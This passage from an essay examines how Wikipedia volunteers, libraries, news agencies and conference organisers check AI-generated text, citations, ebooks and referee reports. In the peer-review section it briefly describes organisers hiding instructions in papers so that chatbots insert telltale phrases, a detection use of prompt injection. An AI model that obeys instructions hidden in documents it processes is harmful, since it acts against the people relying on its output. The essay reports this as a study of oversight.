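Most Wikipedia edits go live immediately, so volunteers have to find bad text while readers can already see it, whereas journals can reject manuscripts before publication. Before ChatGPT, this system worked better than most people had expected.

### Accuracy before chatbots

In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent scientists pairs of articles in their fields, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without telling them which was which. It received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, or roughly four per article, and 123 in Britannica, or roughly three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

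In a long rebuttal published in 2006, Britannica complained that *Nature* had sent reviewers only excerpts of some articles and then counted the missing material as omissions. It also complained that *Nature* had taken some of the text from other Britannica publications and hadn't checked whether the reviewers were right. *Nature* stood by the comparison, arguing that reviewers who didn't know the source would have been equally careless with both encyclopedias. That argument answers the last complaint better than the first two. Wikipedia had about a third more faults in the comparison, though people tend to remember the result as a tie.

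In 2014 Kräenbring and colleagues compared German Wikipedia's articles on 100 common drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. The articles agreed with the textbooks on 99.7% of the facts they included, but covered only about 84% of the textbooks' material. Wikipedia has plenty of knowledgeable editors in science and medicine, so we can't infer much from either study about the reliability of its articles on villages or minor politicians.

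Both studies also compared Wikipedia with what experts already knew, without checking whether its citations supported its sentences. This matters to students because, as *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) points out, university guides often tell them to cite Wikipedia's sources instead of Wikipedia itself.

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined citations in 1,485 biographies. They had a language model split sentences into single claims and judge nearly 100,000 of them against the cited sources that are free to read online. About 27% had no support in those sources. In the introductions, about 19% of claims weren't supported by the rest of the article.

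Many of the claims in the 27% are probably true, so the figure is not an error rate. A book or paywalled article may support some of them. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, which makes a sentence-by-sentence check less reliable. Deciding what counts as support is also hard. When Walden and colleagues judged a sample themselves, their agreement score was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model's judgments matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's.

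### Wiki Education's audit

Wiki Education is a nonprofit that teaches university students and others to write for Wikipedia, and about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors come through its programmes. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes running all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking those articles against their sources.

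Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, fewer than expected. The sources in the rest were real and relevant. But more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that they cited a source for information it didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

As at journals, software can catch most invented references. To check whether a real source supports a claim, an editor has to get hold of the source, perhaps from a library or behind a paywall, and read it. The editor can stop on finding the claim, but has to read much more of a book to establish that the claim isn't there. The editor must then either look for a better source or delete a claim that may be true.

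*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), describes an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real papers in German and French, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. To check this one passage, someone had to read two papers in two foreign languages.

Staff at Wiki Education moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few lines and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then cancelled several of the proposed deletions, although the staff considered the contents entirely invented. The organisation concluded that verifying AI-written articles takes its staff far longer than researching and writing them from scratch.

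One objection is that nobody checked the human-written articles for comparison. A reader in ColinWright's (2026) online thread on *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* called bad citations "a rampant problem on Wikipedia always" and asked for the baseline. Walden and colleagues' figure strengthens this objection. If 27% of claims fail at random, an article with ten cited claims has about a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. So if a single failure was enough to fail an article in the audit, we can learn almost nothing about AI from the two-thirds figure.

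More tellingly, nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. That is far above 27%, and differences in method are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the staff may have been stricter because they knew Pangram had flagged the articles. A better test would have mixed in a hundred or so unflagged articles without telling the staff which were which.

The audit also covers text that people generated between late 2022 and mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since. But the problem remains, according to speakers at a September 2026 panel summarised in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when matching a claim to a source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston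 College, finds some failure of verification in every piece of student work that Pangram flags, though he would probably find failures in some of the unflagged work too.

### Getting newcomers to stop

From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram almost as they made them. It added a training module telling them never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, and automatically emailed people whose work Pangram flagged. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles that term, but only 5% did.

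A mid-2026 follow-up, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the share of students' work flagged by Pangram peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. Most of the work still being flagged is practice exercises and drafts. Guidance probably caused much of the decline, since the two began at the same time. But the organisation admits it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses, and students who know about a detector have a reason to disguise their text.

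When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the author to quote the passage that supports each claim. Anyone who can do this may put the text back. The rule is sensible because it settles whether the text is verifiable without anyone having to prove who wrote it, and it moves the work from the checker to the author. But these authors have a reason to reply, since they have instructors and often a grade at stake. A stranger who adds text and never logs in again won't reply.

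### How many new pages are AI-written

Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 were AI-generated, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. Some of these articles were harmless, and others promoted businesses or political interests. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that finds and repairs such text, estimates that about 20% of new pages were AI-generated in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026.

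A fall of four or five points could be noise, or people may have become better at disguising AI text. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that the share of pages with AI text across the web has been growing by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. If Wikipedia's share really fell while the web's share rose, its rules and volunteers were probably discouraging some people from adding AI text.

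404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes how AI Cleanup began in 2023, after a few editors noticed odd phrasing in articles and reproduced it with ChatGPT. Recognising stock phrases is no longer enough. Ellia Lebleu, one of the founders, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview published on 21 October 2026 that volunteers now also go through editing histories and check whether citations support the claims. 林, who reported on the interview, adds that one volunteer has built an AI tool to help compare claims with sources, though Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

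Volunteers also have to worry about whether their sources are reliable. The French technology site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). An editor who opens one of these sources will find the claim, as the verifiability rule requires, but the reference is still worthless. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) announces that Wikimedia France and Next are working on a moderation tool for these sites. Using a list of bad sites takes much less work than a month of reading, as long as someone keeps the list up to date.

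### Speedy deletion and the March 2026 guideline

The usual week-long deletion debate is far too slow for pages that take a minute to generate. Since 2025, administrators have been able to delete some AI-written pages immediately under a rule called G15. It applies when a page shows clear signs that nobody reviewed the model's output, such as a chatbot's remark to its user or references to works that don't exist. Even a high AI-detector score isn't grounds for speedy deletion.

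G15 works well against careless people, but the Wiki Education audit suggests that only a small minority of AI-written articles contain fake sources. The rest cite real sources that don't support their sentences, and most of these articles have to go through the slower process.

Editors have also restricted the use of AI more generally. In a guideline of 24 November 2025, they said that people shouldn't use language models to create new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025). In March 2026 they voted 40 to 2 for a broader guideline that bars people from using models to generate or rewrite article text. Information Age describes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, and they may use one to translate articles from other language editions if they follow further rules.

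Both exceptions can let errors in. The guideline warns that a model may go beyond copyediting and change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. As for translation, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays translators a monthly stipend and uses language models for most of the work. One translated draft, about the La Bourdonnaye family of France, cited a book and page number for the family's origins. Lebleu looked up the page and found the reference was wrong.

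A complete ban would be simpler to enforce but would deprive smaller language communities of a useful tool. German Wikipedia has considered one anyway, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of the WikiVault system on Korean Wikipedia.

### Fewer editors, more articles

Only about 40 people voted on the March guideline, few for a rule that covers one of the most-read websites in the world. The low turnout fits a longer decline in participation. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied English Wikipedia's editing records from January 2001 to July 2025, excluding known bots and anonymous edits. Monthly edits to articles have fallen about 55% since their peak around 2007, and the number of people making them has fallen about 69%. By those figures, the average remaining editor makes over 40% more edits a month, while the number of articles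 to look after has more than tripled.

Participation has fallen furthest in the discussions where editors settle policy. The share of active editors taking part each month fell from a peak of about 7% to 0.8% by June 2025. The busiest 1% of editors now make a larger share of the edits to articles and most kinds of discussion page than they did before. Reeves and colleagues worry that these editors will burn out, or that their departure would disrupt a lot of work at once. Recruiting replacements may also get harder if fewer people visit the site.

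Later years look bad compared with 2007 because it was the peak of a boom, and a mature encyclopedia may need fewer writers, though not obviously fewer checkers. Reeves and colleagues find little evidence that AI changed these trends in the long run, although activity on policy pages dropped by more than a fifth relative to article editing when ChatGPT came out. But their data stop in July 2025, before speedy deletion, the two guidelines and most of the cleanup work. They also counted edits, and an hour spent reading a source may lead to one edit or none.

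Editors who suspect that a page contains AI text can tag it with a warning, which adds it to AI Cleanup's queue for others to check. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected all 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026. Editors added about 190 a month before December 2025 and about 920 a month after that. Some of the increase must come from editors looking harder for AI text, but every tag still gives volunteers another page to check.

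Three people placed about 70% of the tags. The work has since spread out a little. Between June and September 2026, the busiest tagger's share fell from 53% to 25%, and the number of people tagging rose from 128 to 163. That is encouraging, but the group is still tiny for an encyclopedia of this size.

### Accusing the wrong person

AI has also made it harder for editors to judge newcomers. They used to rely partly on whether a newcomer wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, but Ross told the September panel that plausible machine text has made this signal unreliable. Some editors now treat certain kinds of good writing as suspicious.

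Morgenstern and colleagues compared the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for their tags with the signs of AI writing that 74 students in Vermont described. The students thought AI writing sounded too neutral and unemotional, while the editors thought it sounded too enthusiastic and promotional. Each group seems to have noticed text that didn't suit the setting. That makes the tags useful for finding bad encyclopedia writing, but editors would also tag the work of a human publicist or an overenthusiastic newcomer.

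The reasons have also become less informative. In December 2025, about 80% of them mentioned some feature of the text. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and most only pointed to an outside resource, usually the noticeboard where AI Cleanup discusses cases. A link may be enough if the discussion there is thorough, but the page's author can't easily answer an accusation without knowing what is wrong.

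Nobody knows how many of these accusations are false, because the study didn't test whether the tags were right. Even a fairly accurate editor could make many false accusations. Suppose an editor recognises 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly suspects 5% of human ones. If 15% of new pages are AI-written, about a quarter of the editor's accusations will be wrong. If only 5% are AI-written, about half will be. So as the rules keep more AI text out, honest newcomers will make up a larger share of those accused, unless editors become more careful.

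The March guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, and it requires more than stylistic signs before editors impose sanctions. Alex Lum, an Australian administrator, told Information Age that volunteers often point to em dashes as proof of AI, even though Wikipedia's own style calls for them. Translators are probably at particular risk of being wrongly accused. In a 2023 test cited by Morgenstern and colleagues, 14 detectors classified human writing correctly 96% of the time, but only 76% of the time once it had been machine-translated into English. Those detectors are old now, and machine translation is arguably AI text, but the guideline may allow it.

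### What would show that volunteers are keeping up

One way to test whether volunteers are keeping up would be to draw a random sample of claims from new articles every few months, mix them with claims from articles written before 2022, and have people with library access check them all without knowing which are which. This would be more useful than counting the pages volunteers tag or delete, since that count rises both when they work harder and when there are more bad pages. If the share of unsupported claims in new articles stayed close to the share in older ones, volunteers would be keeping up in the sense that matters most to readers. A rising share would mean they were falling behind, even if they were tagging and deleting more pages.

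Reliability also depends on how quickly editors find AI-written passages. Once they find one, the page history shows when it was added, so researchers could measure how long such passages last and how many people read them first. For new pages, 90 days is a natural deadline for review, because unreviewed articles are hidden from search engines only for that long. After that, readers can find them through a search.

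The list of tagged pages should also stop growing and start shrinking, even in months when the three busiest taggers are away. Someone should check a random sample of the tags against sources and editing histories. If a large share of the tags were wrong, Wikipedia would be keeping AI text out partly by driving away the newcomers it needs to replace its editors.

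## What libraries and wire services show about paid selection

Wikipedia's volunteers choose their own tasks and do much of their checking after the text is public. Libraries and wire services pay people to select material before readers see it, so a bad item normally has to get past them first. Many public libraries have given up part of this selection for ebooks, and the results suggest what their selectors had been keeping out.

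### Choosing books one at a time or all at once

American public libraries lend ebooks mainly through two companies, OverDrive and Hoopla. Librarians choose which OverDrive titles to offer, but a library that uses Hoopla accepts the whole catalogue and pays for each loan. According to 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* (February 2025), a library could limit what Hoopla offered its readers only by capping the price per loan, for example at $5. Such a cap does almost nothing to keep out AI-generated books, which cost so little to produce that they can be priced below it.

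One book available this way was *Fatty Liver Diet Cookbook*, advertised in its subtitle as having 2,000 days of recipes. Its author has no online footprint, and a detection company rated the author's portrait 85% likely to be AI-generated. A librarian considering the book would have had good reason to hesitate over medical advice from an untraceable author, even without proof that a model wrote the recipes.

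A publisher of such books has to persuade each OverDrive library separately. With Hoopla, it only has to get a book into the catalogue once, and readers can then borrow it without anyone at their library having looked at it.

Librarians who choose individual titles make mistakes too. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes how Sondra Eklund, who selects books for a Virginia library system, ordered a children's book about rabbits from a listing that showed only the cover. The book, which Eklund now suspects is AI-generated, included the claim that rabbits make their own clothes. Robin Bradford, a librarian in Washington, bought an audiobook on OverDrive without noticing that the narrator was "Scarlett (synthesized voice)", then found more than 100 others in the collection with the same narrator. Selectors can do little to catch such titles if they can't see inside a book or don't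 have time to look. Nobody seems to have measured what share of each company's catalogue is AI-generated, so the case against whole-catalogue access rests on how that access works and on examples like these.

University libraries have the same problem. *Unexpected AI in the Collections* (Chau, 2025) describes an ebook of AI-summarised material, repackaged by people, that appeared in the University of California's catalogue. No librarian had selected it or known it was coming. It came from a global academic publisher, so following the usual advice to stick to established publishers would not have kept it out. The librarians resented having existing material resold to them in this form, and asked the publisher and their bookseller to identify machine-generated content in future.

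### Moving the screening to the vendor

Within two weeks of the February 2025 investigation, Hoopla told librarians it had revised its collection policy, 404 Media reported. The company now uses software to flag titles with signs such as doubtful authors or abnormal page counts, and trained analysts review each one. Hoopla says that in January 2026 it declined nearly 20,000 titles "for being AI-generated or low-quality" and accepted more than 75,000. If the two figures don't overlap, it turned away about one title in five. Libraries can also now block particular publishers, or everything that publishers have labelled as AI-generated.

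This is a sensible place to screen, because one rejection protects every library that uses the service. But the 20,000 figure doesn't show how well the screening works. It combines AI-generated books with books that are merely bad, and Hoopla doesn't estimate how many of either got through. If 1% of the accepted titles were junk, that would be 750 in a month.

Examining 75,000 titles at ten minutes each would take 12,500 hours, or a month's work for about 80 full-time staff, so software has to decide which books the analysts see. Librarians could estimate the false acceptance rate by reading a few hundred randomly chosen titles that had passed.

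### Marking AI authorship in the catalogue

A library could instead accept AI-generated books and label them, but catalogue records have no obvious place for the label. In *Robots in the Catalog*, a talk from January 2026, the cataloguers Oliver and Echols describe the problems with each option. Naming a model as the author raises the question of whether software can be one. Listing AI as a subject suggests that the book is about AI. A note can say that AI generated the book, but readers can find the note only through a keyword search.

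The problem of cataloguing work by non-human authors predates chatbots. *Cataloging computer-generated resources* (Hovde, 2025) reviews cataloguers' earlier attempts to deal with it. In 1985 the US Copyright Office registered a book of computer-written prose and poetry and listed the program, Racter, as its author.

The Program for Cooperative Cataloging, whose members share records under common standards, updated its guidance on AI in May 2026. In the version Oliver and Echols describe, cataloguers should treat the AI as a "related work", much as a soundtrack's record might point to the film, name the people who used the AI or edited its output, and add suitable genre terms and notes. Practice still varies, and the approaches at three universities in the talk include sending the book back uncatalogued, mentioning AI in the summary that readers usually see first, and estimating how much of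 the work AI did.

Libraries can handle AI-generated books more easily when the books name the AI. In *Member Comment Requested for the Proposed AI/ Computer-Generated Material Policy*, the Illinois library consortium SHARE proposes following the "related work" rule for named programs but warns that unmarked AI material can be difficult to identify. Many unmarked AI books credit human authors who don't exist. Nick Tanzi, a New York librarian, told American Libraries that "the worst policy is policy you can't enforce", and blamed publishers and vendors for not disclosing what they sell.

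Even when a book's use of AI is disclosed, the book can be hard to classify. According to its copyright entry, people wrote about 60% to 80% of the thriller *Fatal Choice* and revised nearly all the rest. IFLS's *AI in Library Collections*, guidance from a Wisconsin library system, distinguishes "AI-generated" works, which have minimal human input, from "AI-assisted" ones, which people write and then improve with AI. *Fatal Choice* could plausibly fit either category.

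IFLS staff research any title that a library reports. If they think it probably contains AI-generated text and the library decides to keep it, they note the suspicion in the catalogue record. The note is fair to readers, but libraries copy each other's records, so a mistaken note about an author who did not use AI could spread to many other catalogues.

### What a library vouches for

Eklund became more careful because "we don't want to put our library's name on something that's not good". A librarian who selects a book vouches that it is authentic (the work the record describes, by the people it names) and worth holding for that library's readers. The librarian doesn't vouch that every sentence in it is true, since libraries hold books that contradict each other.

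A book with an invented author isn't authentic even if its contents are accurate, but a book that is open about its use of AI can be. The librarian then has to decide whether it is worth having. In Boise, Idaho, Sarah Manning had doubts about a picture book because its illustrations came from Midjourney, an image generator that has faced copyright lawsuits. She bought it because the cover disclosed the AI illustrations, a person had written the text, and a reader had asked for it.

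Readers may not draw this distinction. Someone who borrows a guide to wild mushrooms will probably assume the library has some reason to trust it. Librarians can't test the advice, so they usually rely on the reputation of the author and publisher, but an invented author has no reputation. For much the same reason, the New York Mycological Society tells people to buy only from known authors and foragers.

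Librarians can also refuse a book as inauthentic, for example because its author doesn't exist, without judging its opinions. Willison (2025), in *AI-generated slop is already in your public library*, points out that libraries' stand against censorship makes it awkward to remove bad titles. He adds that librarians called low-effort books "vendor slurry" before language models started writing them.

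So a library is a good trust anchor for facts about books, such as whether a title exists and who wrote it, but a much weaker one for the claims inside them. Unselected ebooks with false authors make it less reliable even for facts about books.

### Reporting once and selling to many

Wire services put their names to individual statements, which takes far more work per item. They can afford it because they sell the same report many times. If a report costs F to produce, and c to deliver to each of n customers, the cost per customer is:

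F / n + c

Suppose a reporter's trip costs $2,000 and delivering the story costs almost nothing. Two newspapers splitting the cost would pay $1,000 each, while 1,000 customers would pay $2 each.

Reuters produced about 3.6 million unique stories in 2025, along with 829,000 pictures and 142,000 video stories, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that Reuters had revenue of $853 million and adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of $174 million, which implies running costs of about $679 million. Assigning all of those costs to the stories, and none to pictures, video or events, gives an average of about $190 per story. But 3.6 million stories a year is nearly seven a minute, so many must be very short or largely automated, and an investigation will cost many times the average.

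Reuters also depends heavily on one customer, the London Stock Exchange Group's data business, which supplies Reuters news to financial firms. That customer provides roughly $370 million, which is about 5% of the Thomson Reuters group's revenue and more than two-fifths of Reuters' own revenue. People who trade on the news therefore pay for much of the reporting that everyone else reads.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) employs 2,600 people worldwide, according to the Taipei Times (2025). AFP reported operating expenses of €297 million for 2023. The German news agency dpa made a net profit of €1.6 million on turnover of €107.4 million in 2025.

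This business is vulnerable because a report costs as much to produce when fewer customers want it. If half of them leave, the rest must pay about twice as much, or the agency must report less. dpa expects revenue in its core market to stagnate as newspaper circulation falls. In June 2025 AFP's chief executive announced savings of €12–14 million by the end of 2026 because revenue was declining. Dawn reported that AFP planned to leave 50 to 70 retiring employees unreplaced and cut the cost of its foreign network by about a tenth. It meant to save money abroad by offering fewer jobs with expatriate benefits such as housing, so it won't necessarily have fewer reporters there. AFP still made a profit in 2025, although its commercial sales fell for the first time since 2018.

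### The royal photograph

Agencies don't produce everything they distribute. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children. She had been out of public view since December, the only news of her had been about an operation, and rumours about her health were spreading. The palace said Prince William had taken the picture, and the main agencies sent it to their customers.

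People on social media soon noticed oddities, including one in Princess Charlotte's sleeve. AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, told the BBC that the agencies asked the palace for the original and got no reply, according to the NZ Herald. That evening, AP, Reuters, AFP, Britain's PA and Getty began withdrawing the picture. AFP told customers that the picture "may no longer be used in any manner" and asked them to remove it from their online services immediately, according to Press Gazette's *Four news agencies withdraw manipulated Kate family photo*. The princess apologised the next morning for editing the photograph.

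PBS's *Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo* reports that there was no suggestion the photograph was fake. AP withdrew it because the editing broke AP's rules, which forbid even removing red eye. A looser rule would have avoided some embarrassment, but editors would then have had to decide which alterations to a news picture were harmless.

The check before publication failed. The agencies had worked with the palace for years and distributed its picture, and amateurs found the flaws first. Having several agencies didn't help, because they had all received the same file from the palace. The check after publication worked well. Nieman Lab (2024) notes that doubts about the picture stayed mostly on social media until the agencies withdrew it, and the withdrawal then became mainstream news.

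Chetwynd also said AFP could no longer call the palace "a trusted source for handout pictures", though it would still use its pictures after closer checks, according to E! News' *Kensington Palace Is No Longer a Trusted Source*. In an interview reported in Mediaite's *Kensington Palace No Longer ‘Trusted Source’ At AFP*, Chetwynd said the agency's previous withdrawals of this kind had involved the North Korean and Iranian news agencies. AFP could keep using palace pictures because its staff could inspect each one, whereas DigiNotar's failure made every certificate it had issued worthless.

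### The false report from Poland

On 15 November 2022, an explosion killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Around 1:30 p.m. New York time, an AP reporter told editors that a senior US intelligence official had said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another, so a Russian attack there could have widened the war in Ukraine.

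*Associated Press reporter fired over erroneous story on Russian attack*, the Institute of Mass Information's summary of Washington Post reporting, describes messages between AP editors about whether to publish the story. One editor asked whether AP needed confirmation from another source. Another favoured publishing and wrote, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this". The reporter had told editors that a senior manager had vetted the source, but the manager had approved the source for earlier stories and had no part in this one.

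AP published the alert shortly before 2 p.m. It went to thousands of news outlets, and some, including Reuters, repeated it and credited AP, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. A reader who saw the claim from both agencies still had only one anonymous official's word for it. Fox News broadcast a similar false claim minutes later, citing its own unnamed official. Other outlets waited or reported that nobody yet knew whose missile it was.

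Shortly after midnight, AP warned newsrooms that three US officials contradicted its story. It replaced the story with a correction that afternoon, about a day after the original alert. The missile had most likely come from Ukraine's own air defences.

AP's rules should have prevented this. A manager who knows the source's identity must approve any use of an anonymous source, and a second source must normally back up the information. AP allows an exception when someone in authority gives information so detailed that its accuracy is not in question. AP fired the reporter and reviewed its sourcing standards, according to its own report (Bauder, 2022, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*). Firing the reporter looks a little too convenient as a remedy, because editors had discussed the missing second source and published anyway.

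### What paid selection buys

A news agency has more reason to check a story than any one of its customers does, because its errors reach all of them. Suppose another half-hour of checking costs $50 and makes an error one percentage point less likely, and an error costs each customer $100. A newspaper working alone would spend $50 to save an average of $1, while an agency with 1,000 customers would spend the same $50 to save them an average of $1,000 in total.

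But when an agency waits, all 1,000 customers get the news late. Having many customers therefore makes it much easier to justify checks that take labour, but not checks that mainly take time. Finding a second source for the Poland story would have taken little labour but would have delayed an urgent alert, and editors under pressure are most likely to skip that kind of check.

The same economics keep coverage narrow. A town council's decision may matter a great deal to 5,000 residents but interest only one of the agency's 1,000 customers, so the agency won't send a reporter. Libraries could avoid this limit by taking Hoopla's whole catalogue. That gave readers far more books for the money, but only because librarians stopped choosing them. Paid selection works best for events and books that interest many people, and no customer may be willing to pay to have obscure ones checked.

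## Does AI assistance relieve human curators?

Many curators favour a compromise in which AI handles the high-volume work and people make the decisions. The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy is one version. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) found support for another among 14 people who help run conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. The participants broadly agreed that referees could use AI to tidy a report, but that people should judge whether a paper is original and whether to accept it.

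AI relieves curators only if it removes more checking than it creates. Tools that speed up writing give them more to check, but tools that find probable errors help them check it faster.

### Translating with WikiVault

Korean Wikipedia has roughly a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but, by one editor's estimate, only 2.5% as many active contributors. Its editors therefore translate a lot from English. One of them built WikiVault, with funding and testing from Wikimedia Korea. Editors began using it in May 2025. A language model translates the English article, and other software carries over the links, citations and templates. The editor sees both versions side by side, corrects the Korean and publishes it. WikiVault can also draft an article from web searches, but editors rarely used it for that.

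*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* draws on interviews with 10 of WikiVault's 55 users and editing records from July 2024 to 23 February 2026. WikiVault tags its edits, so the researchers rarely had to guess which text came from AI. They matched 1,767 existing articles edited with WikiVault to similar articles edited without it. They also matched 4,360 new WikiVault articles to others from the same week and broad topic.

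In just under ten months, the 55 editors created 7,607 articles with WikiVault, 11.1% of all new articles, and added 27.0% of all new text. About 20 people used the tool in a typical month, so each averaged nearly 40 new articles a month. Almost 80% of the editors were veterans who had made more than 1,000 edits before trying it.

Reviewing did not keep up with translation. One user compared each translation with the English original and with Google Translate's version, but another usually published immediately and planned to check later. An administrator counted 3,366 articles still in the category for unreviewed translations. That category is older than WikiVault, so some of the articles may not have come from the tool.

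The editing records also suggest that checking lagged. New WikiVault articles were 68% longer than their matches. Editors were about 14 percentage points more likely to cut something from them in the week they were created, but slightly less likely to edit them at all the week after. For existing articles, the chance of an edit the following week rose by 8 percentage points, but this increase faded within a month. But the records would not show checks that found nothing wrong, and the researchers did not measure whether the articles were accurate.

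Editors set up a separate list for unreviewed WikiVault translations and formed a team to work through it. When that wasn't enough, they limited each person's daily use of the tool, starting on 23 February 2026. The editor who proposed the limit feared that someone would otherwise call for banning AI altogether. The limit, like arXiv's cap, slows production to closer to the speed of review. The study's data end on the day the limit began, so they don't cover its effects.

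### What came over from English Wikipedia

WikiVault's users also imported English Wikipedia's editorial choices. An English article may call an athlete "one of the world's best", which one Korean administrator considers a breach of neutrality even when the claim is sourced. English articles also tend to spell Central Asian names as they appear in Russian. The same administrator has noticed more editors treating English Wikipedia's style and fact boxes as correct.

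Another user said that working with WikiVault means assuming the English article's sources are sound, partly because many of them are hard to get in Korea. That assumption is risky because Walden and colleagues couldn't match many claims in English biographies to the cited sources. Translation also weakens the pluralists' hope that readers can compare language editions, since a translated article isn't an independent source.

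Translation doesn't seem to have crowded out local work so far. The amount of new text in articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly steady, and editors organised events to write more about Korea.

The researchers identify three conditions that helped the community learn from WikiVault: legitimacy, limitations and legibility. The tool had legitimacy because a community member built it for a job that editors wanted done. Its main limitation was that people had to switch it on in their settings, which kept the number of users small. Tags made it legible by letting everyone see how much it was producing.

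The tags look like the most important of the three, because without them editors couldn't have listed the unreviewed articles. The settings barrier didn't prevent a backlog, since 55 people were enough to create one. Legitimacy was also incomplete, because the people behind WikiVault expected a long argument about AI and didn't announce it widely until editors could try it.

### Trials with referees

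In the earliest of three large trials, AI commented on referees' reports but did not review the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reports for ICLR 2025 for feedback. The AI asked referees to make vague complaints specific, pointed out passages that might answer their questions, and suggested rewording rude remarks. Of the 18,946 reports that received feedback, referees revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

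Two researchers compared 100 pairs of referee reports without knowing which version had been revised after AI feedback, and they preferred the revised version in 89 pairs. All the pairs came from referees who had followed most of the advice, so the typical improvement across all referees was smaller. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. The feedback probably made reports more useful to authors, but it gave referees more work.

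*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference used AI to review all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Each AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews and gave no score. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead in spotting technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor points than the human reviews did.

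In AAAI's pilot, only 13.8% of the responding referees and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Answering was voluntary, so the responses may not be typical. A conference would save labour only by using fewer people, but the pilot replaced no human referees. Everyone therefore had an extra review to read, and many complained about its length.

The latest trial, at ICML 2026, compared two policies on referees' use of AI. One banned it completely, and the other let referees use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*) took 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and randomly assigned 1,686 of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were almost identical, and reports were about 7% longer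 when AI was allowed.

In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of referees under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a forbidden use. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that made chatbots add telltale phrases to their output. The conference caught 398 referees this way and rejected their own submissions, but the method flagged only about 1.5% of reports written under the ban.

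A second comparison randomly assigned referees to a policy. The detector Pangram classified 52% of the sampled reports under the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 65% under the looser policy. Because AI use was common under both policies, the trial can't show what would happen without it.

About three-quarters of the referees who used AI said it saved them time, but nobody timed them. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which ChatGPT made reports easier to write but didn't reduce the total time, because people had to verify its output. If AI did save the referees time and decisions stayed the same, the compromise looks fairly good. However, accepting the same share of papers doesn't show that the decisions were good, since nobody checked how many of the accepted papers were sound.

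### How good the AI reviews are

To test the AAAI system, Biswas and colleagues used a model to plant 783 flaws in published papers. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It did best on technical errors, at 76%, and worst on flaws in how a paper presented its significance, at 45%. They used another model to judge whether each review had found the flaw, and real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. But people are poor at this task. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reports identified an inserted flaw.

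In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee for each paper.

GPT-5.2 had an advantage because the researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reports averaged almost nine, including minor points that lowered their scores. Journals had published all 82 papers, so the comparison provides little evidence about catching papers that nobody should publish. But GPT-5.2 is well behind the best current models, so AI can probably do better now than this result suggests.

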